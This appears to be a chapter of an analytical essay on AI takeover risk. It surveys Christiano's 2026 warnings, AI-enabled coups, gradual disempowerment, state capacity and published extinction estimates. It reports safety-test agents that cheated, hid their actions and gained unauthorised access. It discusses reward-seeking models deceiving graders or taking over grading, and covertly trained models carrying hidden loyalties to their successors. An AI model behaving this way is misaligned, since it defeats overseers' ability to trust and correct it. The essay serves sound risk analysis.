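In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad objects to an earlier part of the argument. He examines mathematical results that others use to argue that capable agents will tend to seek power, and finds that they fall well short of showing it. Money, like power, helps with most human goals, but few people try to get all of it. That comparison is weakened by the fact that people know they would probably fail, while a much more capable AI might not.

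### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Paul Christiano helped to invent the training method that made chatbots usable, and he recently led safety work at the US government's main AI testing body. On 9 November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with the American president no more able to stop them than one person could stop the American military. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect roughly even odds of a takeover. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect them to go that fast. Wiblin (2026) reproduces the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

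Christiano's warning rests partly on the speed of progress. He expects AI to take over AI research, and he thinks the resulting feedback loop may keep progress accelerating. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he called the data low-confidence. He thinks AI advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks the same could happen in machine learning, which is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power but attracts far more money.

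Christiano said that AI now completes about 40% of the Center for AI Safety's freelance tasks acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier, but the best published score described earlier was 15.8%. He may have had a newer model or more lenient grading in mind. The difference matters because this is one of the few tests of whole projects.

Christiano also worries about what training teaches models. Developers reward models for high scores, and a model that learns to pursue high scores has a reason to deceive the people who grade it or take over the grading. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In 2026 safety tests, AI agents cheated, hid what they had done and gained access they were not meant to have. He sees these incidents as small versions of what a takeover would involve.

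Finally, he doubts that companies could stop in time. Their risk assessments might not reveal that a model had become uncontrollable. If a company noticed and paused, a foreign government might steal the model and carry on, since the company's security is probably too weak to prevent it. The pause would then leave the more careful developer no safer. He therefore wants companies to slow down now, while they improve their security.

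His numerical estimates are less dramatic than the coin flip. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, published in September, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. If the first year passed safely, the risk would be about 6% in each of the next two. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). That may not be an increase, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured as a ratio.

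The size of his concern is not new either. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quotes him putting the chance of a takeover in which many or most people die at 10% to 20%, without giving a date. His view of how soon it could happen seems to have changed most.

The weakest step in Christiano's account is the jump from cheating on a test to seizing a country. Wiblin, who finds Christiano persuasive, notes that the agents in the most serious of the 2026 incidents lacked two things a takeover would need, a view of people as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that such an incident could escalate but expects many people to doubt it, and he lists several ways it could end better. The AI might get its reward and want nothing more, it might judge the attempt too risky, or people might notice while they could still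 reverse the damage.

According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Marcus thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but he sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. That only partly answers Christiano, because a takeover would not have to kill everyone.

Infobae also relays Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano said he was speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, and he acknowledged that he has no quantitative model behind his figures. They are the judgement of a well-informed person with access to much the same public evidence as everybody else, so they deserve more weight than a stranger's guess but much less than a measurement.

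### A coup without soldiers

Until now, even dictators have needed many people to obey them. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. The special forces they counted on to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Military commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag legislators out but had not obeyed. The legislators voted against martial law within hours.

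Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle if it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that established democracies are also vulnerable.

They describe three ways for a plotter to gain control of such systems. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him, perhaps through legal purchases. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep their best model to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on planning and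 hacking before anyone else had one as good.

For a coup that relies on AI to succeed, AI must be able to do the jobs of the people who might refuse to take part, and somebody must put it in those jobs. It must then obey the plotters rather than the law, and defeat whoever still resists. A few armed units may be enough, because soldiers who think a coup has already won often go along with it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh showed in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this is why plotters hurry to capture broadcasting stations.

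If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one model replaced the officers, they would probably all respond in the same way, so the plotters would face one possible refusal instead of 20.

AI could also make a coup harder. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every post at once, which no army of human officers can guarantee. The people who train and check the model would then decide whether it refuses. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend rules against AI helping with coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems so that no single group has them to itself.

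The weakest step is probably getting AI into enough of the right posts before anyone objects. Maven helps to choose targets, but officers still command, and a general who proposed replacing the presidential guard with machines would attract attention. An AI with a secret loyalty avoids this difficulty because other people would install it themselves, thinking it was safe. But this route depends on nobody finding the loyalty, and inspectors have more time to look if governments buy slowly.

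A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* raises the more basic objection that plotters would have to trust AI systems with the power to seize a country, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check during the coup. Misaligned systems could seize power for themselves. If the AI instead handed control to the plotters as instructed, that would suggest developers had largely learned to make AI do what its operators want.

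This should deter a careful plotter more than a reckless one. It also blurs the line between a coup and an AI takeover. A dictator with an army of machines would still be a human governing other humans, so human government would survive in the narrowest sense. But almost everybody would have lost the power to remove him, including the soldiers and officials on whom earlier dictators depended. And if, like Weber's amateur minister, he could neither understand nor overrule the advice he received, nobody else would be left to notice.

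### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose power without any plot or rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears, and the first weakens because people have less to bargain with.

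Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into replacing workers and then into letting AI make decisions, since firms that insist on human supervision will be slower and more expensive. Some people could still grow richer. If the economy became ten times larger while the workers' share fell from 60% to 10%, workers' total income would rise by two-thirds, but their share of spending, and with it their influence over what the economy produces, would fall by five-sixths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call a later stage, in which people struggle to afford land, energy or food that AI-run businesses can use more profitably, absolute disempowerment.

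Their argument about culture is similar. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which has always limited harmful ideologies. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief going without people to hold or spread it. People may also come to rely on AI for news, friendship and advice, and a voter who hears about the government mainly from AI brings less independent judgement to an election.

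A state could stop depending on its people in several ways. Most governments get their tax revenue from citizens, directly or indirectly, but if AI produces most of the income, revenue will come mainly from the AI's owners. Police and soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, but automated forces may do neither. If AI drafts and interprets laws, they may become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI. Elections could continue and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

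Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, would move the problem without solving it. People who once funded the state would depend on it for their income, which would give it economic power over them when it needed them least. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the rules. People as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough.

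The weakest step is the claim that institutions stop serving people they do not need. Retired people do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. Votes can evidently protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers who share their interests, and no country has yet tested whether votes would protect everyone if nobody's labour were needed.

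The closest historical evidence comes from states that live on oil, which Kulveit and colleagues use as their main example of governments that can ignore their citizens. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that relying more on oil and minerals had this effect. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped keep authoritarian rulers in power since around 1980, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, the quality of a country's institutions when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

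*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The criticism is fair, because each stage in these scenarios depends on the last. A long pause in progress would give people time to notice problems, such as appeals against benefit decisions no longer working, and to change the rules. Laws could require human decisions in some jobs even if machines were cheaper, just as most countries banned child labour although it was profitable. Such laws would be harder to keep in the armed forces, where a rival state can gain by ignoring them.

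Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe. They also accept that people struggle to recognise how much institutions depend on human labour, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. This lack of precedent makes their argument difficult to test in advance. The incentives they describe are real, and Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal show officials relying on software to cut costs, but neither case shows a state that has stopped needing its citizens.

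### States that become too strong or too weak

All three accounts so far end with too much power in one place. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier point out in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that the state might instead become too weak. They build on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong enough to hold each other in check. Without that balance, the state either becomes despotic or is too weak to keep order and enforce its laws.

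AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Officials with AI could watch everybody, enforce every minor rule and predict protests. But if companies and private groups adopt AI faster than the government does, they may outmatch its regulators, and citizens may come to prefer private services and arbitrators to public ones. For example, if every taxpayer had an AI that could contest a tax bill for free while the tax office still answered appeals by hand, the office would soon be unable to collect disputed taxes, even though it would still have all its legal powers.

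The obvious remedy in that example is to give the tax office its own AI, but that moves the country back towards the other danger. Bullock, Hammond and Krier therefore recommend building human oversight into agencies as they automate, and they examine how AI changes officials' discretion, the structure of agencies and the ways voters make themselves heard. They show that the two failures call for opposite measures, so a country that guards only against a state that is too powerful could make itself ungovernable. They do not estimate how likely either failure is.

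### Probabilities of three different events

Published estimates of the danger from AI often mix up extinction, takeover and loss of political control. Loss of political control is the broadest of the three, because it also covers gradual disempowerment.

Human extinction and an AI takeover could happen together, but either could also happen without the other. Terrorists could use AI to design a disease that kills everyone without any AI taking over, and a takeover could leave billions of people alive and comfortable. So a low estimate of the risk of extinction does not show that human government is safe.

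The best-known older figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months trying to change each other's minds and mostly failed. The median superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert about 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

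The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT. Some individuals have since given much higher estimates over much shorter periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

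| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 0.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Takeover amounting to an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | About 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover that kills many or most people | No date | 10–20% |
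| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control of AI | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can | No date | About 50% |

The 2022 figures in the table are medians of whole groups, while the 2026 figures come from people who spoke up because they were worried, so the table doesn't show that expert opinion has risen from 3% to 10% or more. A new median for a comparable group would be the best evidence of a shift. The superforecasters' poor record on mathematics is a reason to doubt their view of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to doubt their view of whether a very capable AI would kill people.

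Larger surveys have asked about extinction and disempowerment together. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. The median answer was 5%. Another group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of such questions can evidently change the median answer by a factor of two.

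No large survey appears to ask whether people will keep effective control of collective decisions, which is the question that matters most for government. The 2022 tournament covered deaths, and LEAP's AGI question covers what AI can do at work. The question about "permanent and severe disempowerment" comes closest, but a respondent who expected elections to continue while officials approved whatever an AI recommended might reasonably answer either way.

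A forecaster would also need a way to tell that displacement had happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. A comparable measure for governments might be the share of automated decisions that an official could overturn within a month without stopping the service, though no government publishes this figure.
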